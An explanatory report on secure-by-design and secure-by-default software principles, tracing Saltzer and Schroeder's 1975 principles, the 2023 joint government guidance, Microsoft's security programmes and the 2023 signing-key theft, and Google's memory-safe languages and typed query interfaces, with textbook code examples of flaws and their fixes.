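# Secure-by-design and secure-by-default principles for software and AI systems, and why they are hard to make standard practice

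## What "secure by design" and "secure by default" mean

Software is "secure by design" if its maker built it from the start so that likely attacks fail, above all through choices that rule out whole kinds of flaw. It is "secure by default" if it is safe as delivered, with the important protections already on and at no extra charge. Both principles shift the work of staying safe away from buyers and towards software makers, which official texts usually call manufacturers. Computer scientists had set down most of the underlying ideas by the 1970s. A group of governments adopted both phrases in joint guidance in 2023 and soon extended them to AI systems, but neither principle is yet standard practice.

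### The vocabulary of flaws

A home router is a small computer that passes data between a household and the internet. The data arrives in packets, and a piece of the router's software called a parser reads each packet to work out what it contains. The parser might reserve 500 bytes of memory for a name, then copy in each name without checking its length. If an attacker sends a name 2,000 bytes long, the extra 1,500 bytes overwrite neighbouring memory. If the attacker has chosen those bytes well, the router starts running the attacker's instructions.

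The missing length check is a vulnerability, a flaw in a particular product that an attacker can use. Writing past the end of the memory set aside is a weakness class, a kind of mistake that produces vulnerabilities in many products. A patch is an update that repairs the flaw, here by adding the check. It does nothing until someone installs it, and it does not fix any other place where the programmers forgot the same check.

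A threat model is a written account of what the maker wants to protect and from whom. For the router, it might list strangers on the internet, a guest on the Wi-Fi, and a criminal who has bought an identical router to study. The attack surface is everything those people can reach and try to attack, including the parser, the login page, and any extra service the router runs. Switching off an unused service reduces the attack surface.

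Defenders share information about flaws through public lists. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly known vulnerability its own number. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) list numbers classes of weakness, and a well-kept CVE record includes a CWE number to show what kind of mistake caused the flaw. The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists only flaws that attackers have used. It is run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber-defence agency. CISA (2023) describes it as a "living list" of flaws that carry significant risk to the federal government, whose civilian agencies must fix each one by a due date.

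Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVE entries for 2026 by 13 November, against 48,150 for all of 2025 on another tracker's count. A VulnCheck researcher attributes the rise mainly to people searching code with AI tools. VulnCheck estimates that attackers use about 1.4 per cent of the flaws found, which would be some 1,400 of the year's entries. CISA's KEV catalogue listed 1,814 entries from all years in early December 2026, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*, a tracker that copies CISA's data. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) gives 324 additions up to 27 November, of which 231 carried a 2026 number. The gap between 231 and 1,400 is a good reason to treat the catalogue as a minimum count of the flaws that have done harm, because unlisted flaws may have done harm too.

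### Eight principles from 1975

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder examined how to secure computers shared by many users, where an intruder might well be a legitimate user of the same machine. They explained that this is hard because security is a negative requirement. The builder has to prevent all unauthorised use, and so has to show that every possible threat has been anticipated. Testers had broken into every general-purpose system they tried. Since "no one knows how to build a system without flaws", Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious.

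- Economy of mechanism: keep the protective parts of a system small and simple enough for someone to inspect line by line.
- Fail-safe defaults: refuse access unless a rule grants it.
- Complete mediation: check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance.
- Open design: rely on keys and passwords that people can guard, never on attackers' ignorance of how the system works.
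- Separation of privilege: where feasible, require two keys held by different people, as banks do for safe-deposit boxes.
- Least privilege: give each program and each user only the access that the task needs.
- Least common mechanism: let users share as little machinery as possible, because anything they share can leak information between them.
- Psychological acceptability: make protections so easy to use that people apply them correctly as a matter of routine.

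Saltzer and Schroeder credit fail-safe defaults to E. Glaser, who suggested the idea in 1965. The argument for it starts with the fact that somebody will overlook something in any large system. For example, an administrator managing a thousand company folders on one machine might forget the salary folder. Under a permission scheme, only people the administrator has listed may open a folder, so the payroll clerk is locked out and calls to complain, and the mistake lasts an hour. Under an exclusion scheme, everyone may open a folder except the people listed, so the entire company can open the salary folder, and nobody reports the mistake because the payroll clerk can work as usual.

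Users notice at once when a system wrongly refuses them access, because it interrupts their work. They seldom test whether they can do things they shouldn't, so access granted by mistake can go unnoticed for years. Saltzer and Schroeder apply the same reasoning to errors in the code that checks access, which also tends to produce the default outcome when it fails.

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" calls a wrongful refusal "a safe situation, since it will be quickly detected". That is true of a salary folder, but less true of a patient's record that a doctor needs in the middle of the night. Wrongful refusals can also weaken security over time, because an administrator who keeps getting angry calls about them has a reason to give everyone access to everything.

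The principle of psychological acceptability applies to that administrator. Saltzer and Schroeder say that an interface should be easy enough for users to protect themselves "routinely and automatically", and that it should match users' own idea of their protection goals. Someone who wants only a sister to see some photographs, but is given a table of numeric permission codes, has to translate that wish into codes and will sometimes get it wrong. On this view, a protection that people habitually misapply is badly designed, even if its mechanism is sound. Most of the arguments governments later made against leaving security settings to customers apply this idea.

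Saltzer and Schroeder also borrow two notions from physical security, which they warn apply imperfectly to computers. The first is the work factor, the effort needed to get past a protection compared with the attacker's resources. There are 456,976 (26⁴) possible four-letter passwords, which may be enough against a person typing guesses at a terminal, but a machine that tries a million a second can test them all in less than half a second. If a manufacturer sets the same password on every unit of a product and prints it in the manual, an attacker needs only one guess. The second notion is compromise recording, which means keeping reliable evidence of break-ins. They thought it was of limited use in computers because a clever intruder can erase the evidence. They did not mean any of the principles as absolute rules, but they treated a violation as a sign of possible trouble and a reason to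 review the design.

### The joint guidance of 2023

Ten agencies from seven countries jointly published CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023) on 13 April 2023. They were CISA, the National Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation from the United States, and the cyber-security authorities of Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand, which had two. The overview, headed "Vulnerable by Design", says that software makers have long relied on fixing flaws after customers are already using the product, and have left customers to install the fixes at their own expense.

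The agencies define a secure-by-design product as one built in a way that "reasonably protects against malicious cyber actors" who try to reach devices, data and connected infrastructure. A secure-by-default product is "resilient against prevalent exploitation techniques out of the box without additional charge". The definition includes price because the agencies see security features as being like seatbelts, which come with every new car. "Reasonably" and "prevalent" are too vague for anyone to test a product against either definition. The agencies are more concrete when they remark, almost in passing, that a large set of vulnerabilities comes from a relatively small number of root causes. If so, a maker who removes one root cause eliminates many future vulnerabilities at once, including those nobody has found.

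For the home router, writing the packet parser in a memory-safe language is an example of security by design. Such a language stops a program from reading or writing memory it should not touch, so the 2,000-byte name can't overwrite other data. The owner has no patch to install for that mistake and no setting to get wrong. Google's work with memory-safe languages is the best-documented case. Giving each router its own strong password, printed on the underside, is an example of security by default, because there is no shared factory password for a stranger to look up.

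Each measure leaves the other attack open. Anyone who guesses the password "admin" can log in to a router that uses it, even if the router's parser is perfect. A unique password prevents this, but a single packet can still compromise the router if its parser is badly written, because that attack doesn't require logging in. The measures also require different amounts of work from the maker. Changing how the factory sets passwords is a modest job, while replacing a parser in a product line with years of old code may be a large one.

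The agencies ask makers to follow three general principles. The first is to take ownership of customers' security outcomes, which means makers should judge themselves by whether their customers get broken into rather than by how much they spend on security. The second is "radical transparency and accountability", which includes publishing complete and accurate CVE records with the root cause filled in. The agencies warn against treating a high number of CVEs as a bad sign, because a company that tests its code thoroughly will find and report more flaws. The third is leadership from the top, because senior executives usually make the spending decisions rather than engineers.

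A long list of tactics follows the principles. Some of the design tactics, such as parameterised queries, remove a class of weakness. Many websites build a database command by pasting a visitor's text into it, so a visitor who types a fragment of a command in place of a name can make the database carry it out, an attack called SQL injection. With a parameterised query, the program sends the command and the visitor's text separately, and the database treats the text only as data. Web template frameworks that automatically neutralise visitors' input similarly protect against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a page that other people then open. Memory-safe languages also remove a class of weakness.

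Other design tactics find flaws or limit the damage they do. Makers should have colleagues review code, run automated tests on it, keep a list of the components inside each product, and invite outside researchers to report problems without fear of a lawsuit. They should also build several layers of defence, so that an intruder who gets past one meets another. These tactics are sensible, but they give weaker assurance than ruling a mistake out. The agencies put both kinds in one list, so a maker could adopt most of it and still leave its largest source of vulnerabilities in place.

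The default tactics are more concrete:

- no password shared by every unit of a product
- multi-factor authentication, a login that needs a second proof of identity besides the password, switched on for administrators unless they opt out
- single sign-on, which lets staff use one well-guarded account for many programs, at no extra cost
- good-quality activity logs at no extra cost, so that investigators can reconstruct a break-in
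- removal of old, unsafe features, even where that breaks compatibility with older equipment
- as few security settings as possible, since each one adds to the user's mental load

On the last point, the agencies go further than most makers would. They write that ideally "a setting should not exist", because the product should simply behave in the safest way.

### Hardening guides and loosening guides

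Many products come with a hardening guide, which is a set of instructions for making the product safe after purchase. For the router, these might be to change the password, turn off remote management and disable the old form of Wi-Fi encryption. The agencies want makers to shrink such guides by building the protections into the product, and eventually to replace them with loosening guides, which start from safe settings. For an owner who wants to manage the router from work, a loosening guide would include instructions for turning on remote management, which is off by default, and a warning that this lets anyone on the internet reach the login page.

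The change matters because many customers have never heard of the hardening guide for their product, which leaves them exposed. If the product instead ships with secure settings and a loosening guide, customers who don't know about the guide are still protected. Glaser made the same argument in 1965 about forgetful administrators.

The second edition of the guidance, CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, explains at more length why hardening guides fail. Some are hard to find, and some are so complex that the customer has to write software to follow them. Others assume the reader understands how attackers work, and a few come from engineers who don't, so even customers who follow every step gain little. Above all, the guides make millions of customers each repeat work that the maker could do once.

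The agencies also argue, less convincingly, that a hardening guide can serve as a roadmap for attackers because it lists the product's unsafe features. A loosening guide lists unsafe features too. Elsewhere in the second edition, when defending transparency, the agencies dismiss worries about a "roadmap for attackers" and say that attackers are doing fine without one. The wasted effort and the inaction of ordinary customers are enough to justify loosening guides.

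### What changed in October 2023

CISA and 17 partners published the second edition in October 2023. Eight of the partners were new, including agencies from Norway, the Czech Republic, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. In *Secure by Design* (2023), David Wheeler of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, reports that the document grew from 14 pages to 36, mostly through added detail.

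The definitions barely changed, but the agencies now state that secure by default "is a form of secure by design", so the term "secure by design" covers both. They also say that an existing product can become secure by design over several versions, which is important because most software in use was written before its maker adopted safer practices. They accept a unique strong password for each device as an alternative to making the owner choose one during installation.

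Most of the new pages explain how makers can show outsiders that they are serious about security. A maker might publish the share of administrators who use multi-factor authentication, or the share of customers running the latest version. It might also name the executive in charge or publish a plan for moving to memory-safe languages. The agencies say customers should ask hard questions before they buy, which they call "secure by demand". They also propose that programs keep reminding administrators who have left multi-factor authentication off, just as a car chimes until the driver buckles up. They criticise charging extra for single sign-on, which they call an "SSO tax", because it makes good account security cost more than many small organisations can afford.

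The October edition softened the April edition's position on one point: techniques that make memory errors harder to exploit without preventing them. The April edition called these techniques "insufficient to be viewed as secure-by-design". The October edition drops that judgment and says they may help legacy code in the shorter term, though it still presses for memory-safe languages. Makers with millions of lines of old code will find the later wording easier to accept, but it also makes the secure-by-design label easier to claim.

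The revision also extended the guidance to AI. CISA addressed its notice of the update to makers of "artificial intelligence software systems and models," among others. The agencies say that all three general principles apply to AI systems and that some of the practices may need to be adapted. They do not specify which ones.

### What the agencies concede

Both editions state that products which are secure by design "will continue to suffer vulnerabilities". A memory-safe parser in the router, for example, cannot corrupt memory, but its programmer can still misread the rules for a type of packet and let through traffic that the router should block. CISA and its partners add that a company's CVE count may rise at first because it is examining its own code more closely, so a higher count in the first year or two does not necessarily mean the approach is failing.

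They also accept that the approach may raise development costs. They expect makers to recover the money later through cheaper maintenance and fewer patches, but they give no figures for the added costs or the savings, and a company that has to ship a product this quarter may not be persuaded. They say smaller makers may struggle with many of the recommendations. Wheeler adds that some of the specifics may be impractical for open-source software, the freely shared code inside many commercial products, especially where users do not pay the developers.

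The guidance is not binding. The agencies state that it does not automatically serve as a regulatory document, and the pledge that CISA later built on it is voluntary. Even makers who want to follow the guidance may have customers who won't upgrade. The agencies report important cases, often involving network protocols, in which customers were unwilling or unable to adopt better standards, sometimes because they feared that an upgrade would break something that worked. They say makers should supply tools that make upgrading less risky, give customers reasons to stay current, and not let them remain vulnerable indefinitely.

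## Microsoft's company-wide security programmes, 2002 to 2026

Microsoft used the phrases "secure by design" and "secure by default" nearly two decades before governments adopted them. It began company-wide security programmes in 2002 and 2023, both after attacks that publicly embarrassed it. Between the two, according to a US government inquiry, the company gave security less priority.

### The worms of 2001 and the Gates memo

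A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without anyone opening a file. In July 2001, a worm called Code Red began spreading through Microsoft's web server software, Internet Information Server (IIS). It got in through an indexing add-on that, like the router's packet parser, failed to check the length of its input. Nimda, which appeared that September, spread through IIS, email and shared folders. Windows 2000 Server installed IIS and the add-on by default. Many owners of infected machines did not know they were running a web server, so they had no reason to install the patch Microsoft had released a month before Code Red.

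According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Managing Expectations on Trustworthy Computing* (2003), Microsoft then did not try to lock down even its products for large organisations before shipping them. The article gives this as one cause of SQL Slammer, a worm that hit Microsoft's database servers in January 2003 through a network port that customers had left open to the internet.

On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman and chief software architect, wrote to every employee that when new features compete with security, "we need to choose security". He wanted products to "emphasize security right out of the box". He also wanted computing to be as dependable as electricity, water and the telephone, as Silicon UK's *Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing* recounts.

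The Register, a technology news site, published the memo with a scornful introduction. Gates's example of good security work was a change to the Outlook email program that stopped malicious attachments from launching automatically, and The Register pointed out that Microsoft had made the change only after years of public humiliation. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted the memo as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, but thought it more likely to succeed than the others because it came from the top of the company.

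Microsoft halted development for security training. The plan was for 7,000 programmers to stop work in February 2002, according to *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, a USENIX slide that cites the New York Times.

### The Security Development Lifecycle

Microsoft followed the training with "security pushes", in which whole teams searched nearly finished products for flaws. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes how the company then turned these emergency efforts into a permanent process. Microsoft launched the process in July 2004, according to its *A Decade of SDL*, and made it compulsory for software that handles personal data, runs in an organisation or connects to a network, but exempted stand-alone games for young children.

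A team adding a photo-sharing feature to an office program would go through these steps:

1. Training. Every engineer takes a security course each year. Lipner and Howard write that new graduates, even those who had studied security, were likelier to have met cryptography than buffer overruns.
2. Planning. A central security team assigns an adviser, known inside Microsoft as the "security buddy", who stays with the product until release.
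3. Threat modelling. The team takes the feature component by component and lists what needs protection, how an attacker could reach it, how likely the harm is and what will prevent it. One entry might be a malformed picture that takes over the program displaying it. The team also measures the attack surface and questions anything that enlarges it.
4. Coding. Programmers follow rules that ban dangerous functions. Automated scanners and colleagues check the code, and "fuzzing" tools bombard the feature with malformed pictures to see whether it breaks.
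5. Security push. Once the feature works, the team reviews and tests the code again, including old code carried over unchanged from earlier versions.
6. Final Security Review. Two to six months before release, the central team questions the developers and re-examines bugs they had dismissed as harmless. For a major release it also tries to break in.
7. Response. After release, the team studies each reported flaw and may add a new check to the scanners so that the same mistake doesn't recur.

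The best-known banned function is strcpy, which copies text into a block of memory without checking whether it fits. Its replacements require the programmer to state the block's size. Banning such functions comes closer than the other steps to ruling out a class of weakness, but a programmer can still state the wrong size. Most of the process finds mistakes after someone has made them. *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Building More Secure Software*, a later article by Howard, includes the heading "You'll Never Reach Zero Security Vulnerabilities".

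Microsoft's security team considered threat modelling the most valuable step, partly because it prevents flaws that never appear in bug counts. The team saw little value in hiring people to break into the finished product. Lipner and Howard argue that if such a test finds many flaws, the earlier steps have failed and the team should go back to them. Lipner and Howard, who were describing their own programme, call these judgments anecdotal.

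### Windows XP Service Pack 2

Windows XP had included a firewall since 2001, but Microsoft left it off by default. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a Windows service that listened for network connections on ordinary PCs. The firewall would have blocked the worm on most home machines if their owners had known to turn it on.

Service Pack 2, a free update released in August 2004, turned on the firewall, which blocked unsolicited incoming connections unless the owner had made an exception. The update also restricted access to the service that Blaster had used, blocked pop-up windows in the browser, and pressed owners to accept automatic patches. Lipner and Howard write that changes planned for the update eliminated a significant number of the vulnerabilities that outside researchers were reporting in earlier versions of Windows.

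Programs that wait for other machines to contact them stopped working properly, including some multiplayer games, file-transfer programs and tools that companies used to manage staff PCs remotely. Microsoft published a list of dozens of affected programs with instructions for opening the firewall to them, which was in effect a loosening guide. Some large employers put off the update until they had tested their own software. The breakage also supported Glaser's 1965 argument, since owners quickly noticed when a game was blocked.

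Microsoft applied the same policy to its database, SQL Server 2005. Directions on Microsoft's *SQL Server 2005 Toes Trustworthy Line* (2005) presents an installation with fewer points of attack as an improvement, but warns that some new features might cause problems for existing applications.

### What the vulnerability counts can prove

In an interview that Microsoft published, Howard said that Windows Server 2003, the first operating system built with large parts of the process, had 63 per cent fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in its first year than Windows 2000. eWeek reported that Microsoft had counted 62 security bulletins, the notices that accompany patches, for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, a fall of 61 per cent. Lipner and Howard compared the two years before and after the SQL Server 2000 service pack that followed the product's security push, and reported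 fewer bulletins afterwards.

David Litchfield, an outside researcher who compared Microsoft's database with Oracle's, also credited Microsoft's process for its database's very low flaw count since 2002. Microsoft's *Benefits of the Security Development Life Cycle* (2006) quotes him as saying that what the company learned from its "screw ups" was "ploughed back into the cycle".

*Results, Not Resolutions*, published on Schneier on Security in January 2002, warned that progress towards trustworthy software would be hard to measure, and these counts show why. A count of known flaws depends on how hard people look. The people who looked for flaws in Windows 2000 in 2000 were a different and probably smaller group than those who examined its successor in 2003, which would make the fall more impressive. But fewer customers had moved to the newer system, which would make it a less tempting target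 and could explain part of the fall. Nobody measured either effect. A single bulletin can also cover several flaws, and Microsoft decided how to group them. It rated the severity of the Windows 2000 bulletins retrospectively, because it had no formal scale when that system came out.

The products had also changed. Windows Server 2003 no longer installed IIS by default, so a flaw in the web server endangered fewer customers and could receive a lower severity rating. Customers were safer, but lower ratings for this reason don't show whether Microsoft's programmers were writing better code. The SQL Server comparison follows one product as it ages, and researchers tend to find the easy flaws first, so the count might have fallen anyway. Lipner and Howard called it "premature" to make conclusive claims from small samples.

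AI has since shown that a bug count can change greatly when only the search method changes. For *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever*, Dudley and Burke (2026) obtained an internal Microsoft presentation about Mythos, an AI model that Anthropic had lent to selected software makers. In April 2026, the model found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Those bugs were already in the code, and a public count for March would have missed them.

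Fuzzing gives better evidence than bulletins, because a tester can hold the effort constant by sending the same number of malformed files to an old version and a new one. Lipner later cited fuzz tests in which the researcher Dan Kaminsky found significantly fewer vulnerabilities in Microsoft's software. These results, together with Litchfield's judgment, make it likely that the process improved the code, although the 63 per cent figure does not measure the size of the improvement.

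### The stolen signing key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that investigators link to the Chinese government read email belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, published in April 2024 by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and private experts.

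When someone logs in to webmail, an identity system issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. The mail service checks the signature instead of asking for the password again, so anyone who steals the key can create valid tokens in other people's names. Storm-0558 had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts.

Two failures made it possible to read government email with an old consumer key. The first was that the key still worked. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021, but staff replaced consumer keys by hand, and that year they stopped altogether after a manual change contributed to a major cloud outage. Microsoft had automated key replacement for its business customers but never finished doing so for consumers, and it had no alarm to alert staff to the age of active keys. The second failure was that Microsoft, at customers' request, had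 begun publishing its consumer and business keys in one list without properly updating the software that tells the two apart. Exchange Online, its email service for organisations, therefore accepted passes signed with the consumer key. Together, these failures let the group open almost any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

The Security Development Lifecycle was poorly suited to catching this. Microsoft had designed it for products that a team finishes and ships, with a review before release, whereas a cloud service changes constantly and has keys that need managing for years. Threat modelling might still have caught the danger. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that other cloud companies had redesigned their identity systems after hackers targeted such systems in 2009. Google, for example, recorded many of its tokens in a database as it issued them, so it could recognise a forged token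 even if the signature was valid. Every safeguard on the Board's list was already in use at one or more major providers.

The Board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft had a "corporate culture that deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management". It quoted Gates's 2002 memo at length and wrote that the company had "drifted away from this ethos". The Board based its conclusions partly on Microsoft's conduct after the intrusion. In September 2023 the company announced that the hackers had probably taken the key from a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when a program fails. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, but it corrected the statement only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. When the Board published its report, Microsoft still did not know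 how the hackers had got the key.

The Board's conclusion about Microsoft's culture is harder to prove than a missing alarm. The Board accepted that any one of the failings "might be understandable" by itself, but it relied on the pattern, which also included a separate Russian intrusion into Microsoft's corporate email that the company disclosed in January 2024. *Whistleblower Says Microsoft Dismissed Warnings About a Security Flaw* (Dudley and Burke, 2024) describes an earlier case. A former engineer said he had warned Microsoft in 2017 about a weakness that Russian hackers later used against US agencies, and that managers had put off a fix for fear of losing government business. He said his colleagues agreed that the problem was huge but disagreed "that we should move quickly to fix it". This is one man's testimony, but it is consistent with the Board's findings.

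### Charging extra for the logs

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the theft on 15 June 2023, using an alert its staff had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert monitored a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records access to mailboxes. Only customers who paid for a premium service, as the State Department did, could see that log. An organisation on a cheaper plan could have had the same intruder in its mailboxes without having this record to check.

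Two months earlier, the joint guidance had asked makers to supply good-quality logs at no extra cost. The intrusion showed why this mattered, and in July 2023, under pressure from CISA and members of Congress, Microsoft agreed to give more customers the logs without the premium fee. A customer deciding whether to pay can't know which week's records it will need, and by the time it finds out, those records may not exist. Charging does have some justification, since logs take up storage and many small customers will never read them. But the Cyber Safety Review Board wrote that the practice "should stop". It wanted every cloud provider to log all access to customers' business data, including the provider's own access, and to keep the logs for at least six months at no extra charge.

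Even when logs are free, someone still has to read them. The State Department's alert had produced false alarms before, and the activity it flagged could have passed for normal, but staff investigated anyway and discovered the intrusion.

### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced its second programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, while the Board was still at work. In the launch email, Microsoft (2023) acknowledged that the move from packaged software to cloud services meant it had to change how it did security. After the Board reported, Microsoft put security ahead of "all other features", made it a consideration in hiring, and tied part of senior leaders' pay to progress on security plans (*Security above all else*, 2024). Cybersecurity Dive reported that by September 2024 the company had named 13 deputy security chiefs, each responsible for particular products.

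Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) put the effort at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. Some of that work addressed the faults behind the 2023 theft. According to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025), the company moved its signing keys into hardware security modules, which are designed to prevent keys from being copied out, and was using one standard software kit to check 90 per cent of the tokens from its business identity system.

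The latest figures come from Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), published in July:

- Phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, which defeats fake login pages, protects 99.97 per cent of "user/device pairs" at Microsoft.
- The company has cut off public access to more than 732,000 resources and removed 1.4 million unused apps.
- Default settings stop 83 per cent of its software build systems from fetching components from unapproved sources.
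- More than 99 per cent of full-time employees have completed compulsory security training.

The first figure is higher than the 92 per cent that Practical 365's *Practical Protection* quoted from an earlier report, but the two aren't directly comparable because the earlier figure counted "employee productivity accounts". Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) also states that three objectives have reached their target, three are nearly complete and twelve have made significant progress. The programme had 28 objectives in April 2025. If it still has 28, ten are in none of those groups.

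Nearly all the figures describe Microsoft's internal work. The joint guidance asked software makers to judge themselves by whether their customers' systems get broken into, and nothing in the list measures that. One item aimed at customers is Baseline Security Mode, which applies safer settings to Microsoft 365 at no additional cost. Microsoft describes it as "secure-by-default configuration" and advises customers to enable it, but under the guidance's definition, a setting that customers have to find and enable is not yet a default.

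Outside opinion of the initiative varies widely. In *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*, Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, called it "a beacon of proactive security". In Heise's *Microsofts Secure Future Initiative*, the German journalist Jürgen Schmidt dismissed it as "security theater". Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* questioned the claim that this was history's largest security effort, since Microsoft hadn't halted development of its core products as it had in 2002. The Board had suggested that Microsoft consider giving security work priority over new cloud features until it had made substantial improvements.

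Geller (2026), in *Accountability, oversight and AI*, reports that Microsoft's leaders now say they see results from the change in culture. When Dudley and Burke asked about the bugs that Mythos had found, most of which Microsoft had yet to patch in mid-May, a spokesperson replied that security was the company's "most important priority" and that teams were using AI to find and fix flaws as fast as possible. Microsoft declined to say how many it had fixed since. An engineering manager had told colleagues that the bugs were "not profound and exotic, but they're real". That description is uncomfortable after two decades of scanners and reviews, though the bugs may reflect the age of the code more than the current programme.

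### Keeping a programme alive

Microsoft's engineers kept following the Security Development Lifecycle, and Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) describes how they adapted it from Windows to the company's other products. But the first programme gradually lost its authority. In 2014 Microsoft closed the separate Trustworthy Computing group and moved its staff into other divisions. By 2021, after changing old keys by hand had contributed to an outage, the company could stop changing them without anyone making it decide what would replace the practice.

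That decision is easy to understand, because an outage brings complaints from customers within minutes, while a key that should have expired may bring none for years. Without a recent disaster to remind managers of the security risk, they will tend to put avoiding outages first. Automatic controls are a better safeguard against this than a memo. If Microsoft had automated the rotation of its consumer keys, or set an alarm for old ones, the key would have expired on schedule whether or not any executive was thinking about security that year. The build-system defaults in the current initiative have the same advantage, because they apply unless a team does something to get round them.

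Pay and leadership are weaker supports for the programme, because Microsoft itself sets the plans and milestones by which it judges its leaders, and leaders change roles. Charlie Bell, who led the initiative, has handed security to Hayete Gallot and moved to a role in engineering quality, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Overhauls Security Leadership as AI Expands Enterprise Attack Surface*. The change may do no harm, but it tests whether the programme depends on the people who started it.

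The Cyber Safety Review Board proposed that CISA check each year which safeguards the major cloud providers had in place and publish the results, naming any company that refused to answer. Microsoft would then have had to report how it protected its keys every year, not only after a scandal. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members.

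## Google's removal of whole classes of flaw through languages and libraries

While Microsoft's process mostly finds existing mistakes, Google has put much of its effort into languages and libraries that stop programmers from making certain mistakes. In *Safe Coding*, Kern (2025), a security engineer at Google, justifies this approach by arguing that training and bug-hunting have not reduced the most common dangerous flaws to an acceptable level, because ordinary programming tools make those flaws too easy to write.

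### Use-after-free errors and Rust

A program asks for a block of memory when it needs to store something and gives the block back when it has finished. In the language C, the programmer decides when to give it back. These lines get the order wrong:

```c
char *name = malloc(16);   // ask for 16 bytes
strcpy(name, "Ana");
char *label = name;        // a second pointer to the same bytes
free(name);                // give the bytes back
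printf("%s", label);       // read them anyway
```

Both `name` and `label` are pointers, meaning each holds the address of the block. Freeing the block does not change `label`, which still holds the old address. The program may then reuse those 16 bytes for something else, such as a message from the network. An attacker who gets data into the block at the right moment controls what the program reads through `label`. If the program reads the address of its next instruction from there, the attacker can take over the program. Using a pointer after its block has been freed is called a use-after-free error.

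The mistake is easy to see in five lines but harder to see in a large program, where the `free` and the last use may sit in different files that different people wrote years apart. A programmer who notices that the program never frees some memory, and adds the missing `free`, can create the error in code they have never read.

Rust, a newer language for the same kinds of work as C and C++, rejects the equivalent program:

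```rust
let name = String::from("Ana");
let label = &name;         // label borrows name
drop(name);                // error: cannot move out of `name`
println!("{label}");       //        because it is borrowed
```

Every value in Rust has one owner, here `name`, and Rust frees the memory when the owner goes out of use. Other parts of the program can borrow the value through a reference such as `label`. The compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, works out how long each reference stays in use and rejects any program in which a reference could outlive its value. These checks happen before the program runs, so they don't slow it down. Java, Go and Python prevent the same error with a garbage collector, which frees memory only once nothing refers to it. Garbage collection takes some running time, which can matter in an operating system or a phone's radio.

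The compiler can't always determine whether a program will read past the end of a list, so Rust checks the position while the program runs and stops the program if the position is out of range. The 2,000-byte name from the router example would crash a Rust parser, but it would not put the attacker's instructions into memory. Kern writes that the overhead of these checks is often negligible.

Some code has to do things the compiler cannot check, such as controlling hardware or calling a library in C. Rust allows this only inside blocks marked `unsafe`, where the programmer is responsible for memory safety. Kern recommends wrapping each block in a small module that the rest of the program cannot misuse. Reviewers then know which few modules need an expert's attention.

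A C compiler can remove safety checks that a careful programmer wrote. Kern gives the example of a function that adds two non-negative numbers to get a position in a list, then checks for overflow by testing whether the total is negative. The C standard lets compilers assume that such a sum never overflows, so GCC, a widely used compiler, deletes the check as redundant. If the sum does overflow, the finished program reads memory far outside the list.

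### SQL injection and typed interfaces

The joint guidance of 2023 recommended parameterised queries against SQL injection, but a programmer can forget a recommendation. Suppose a bank's website, written in Go, looks up a balance like this:

```go
query := "SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE owner = '" + name + "'"
rows, err := db.Query(query)
```

For a visitor who types `Ana`, this works. For a visitor who types `' OR '1'='1`, the database receives:

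```sql
SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE owner = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The visitor's first quotation mark ends the name early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, it returns every customer's balance. The parameterised version sends the name separately:

```go
rows, err := db.Query("SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE owner = ?", name)
```

The database now looks for a customer whose name really is `' OR '1'='1` and finds nobody. (AI systems that read instructions and data as one stream of text have no equivalent of the question mark, which makes prompt injection harder to remove.)

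Both versions compile, because `db.Query` accepts any text as its command. By the time the text arrives, nothing in it shows which parts came from the programmer and which from the visitor. Google replaced the function with one that accepts only a special type of value, `TrustedSqlString`. Programmers can build such a value only from text that appears in the program's own source code:

```go
safeDB.Query(query)   // does not compile: query is ordinary text
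```

In Go, the library enforces this with a private type that outside code cannot name. Go automatically converts text written directly in the source to that type, but not a variable such as `name`. A programmer who wants to use the visitor's name therefore has to pass it as a parameter, even if they don't know about SQL injection.

Google protects web pages against cross-site scripting in a similar way. Its templates neutralise visitors' text, and a browser feature called Trusted Types blocks ordinary text from reaching functions that could run it as code.

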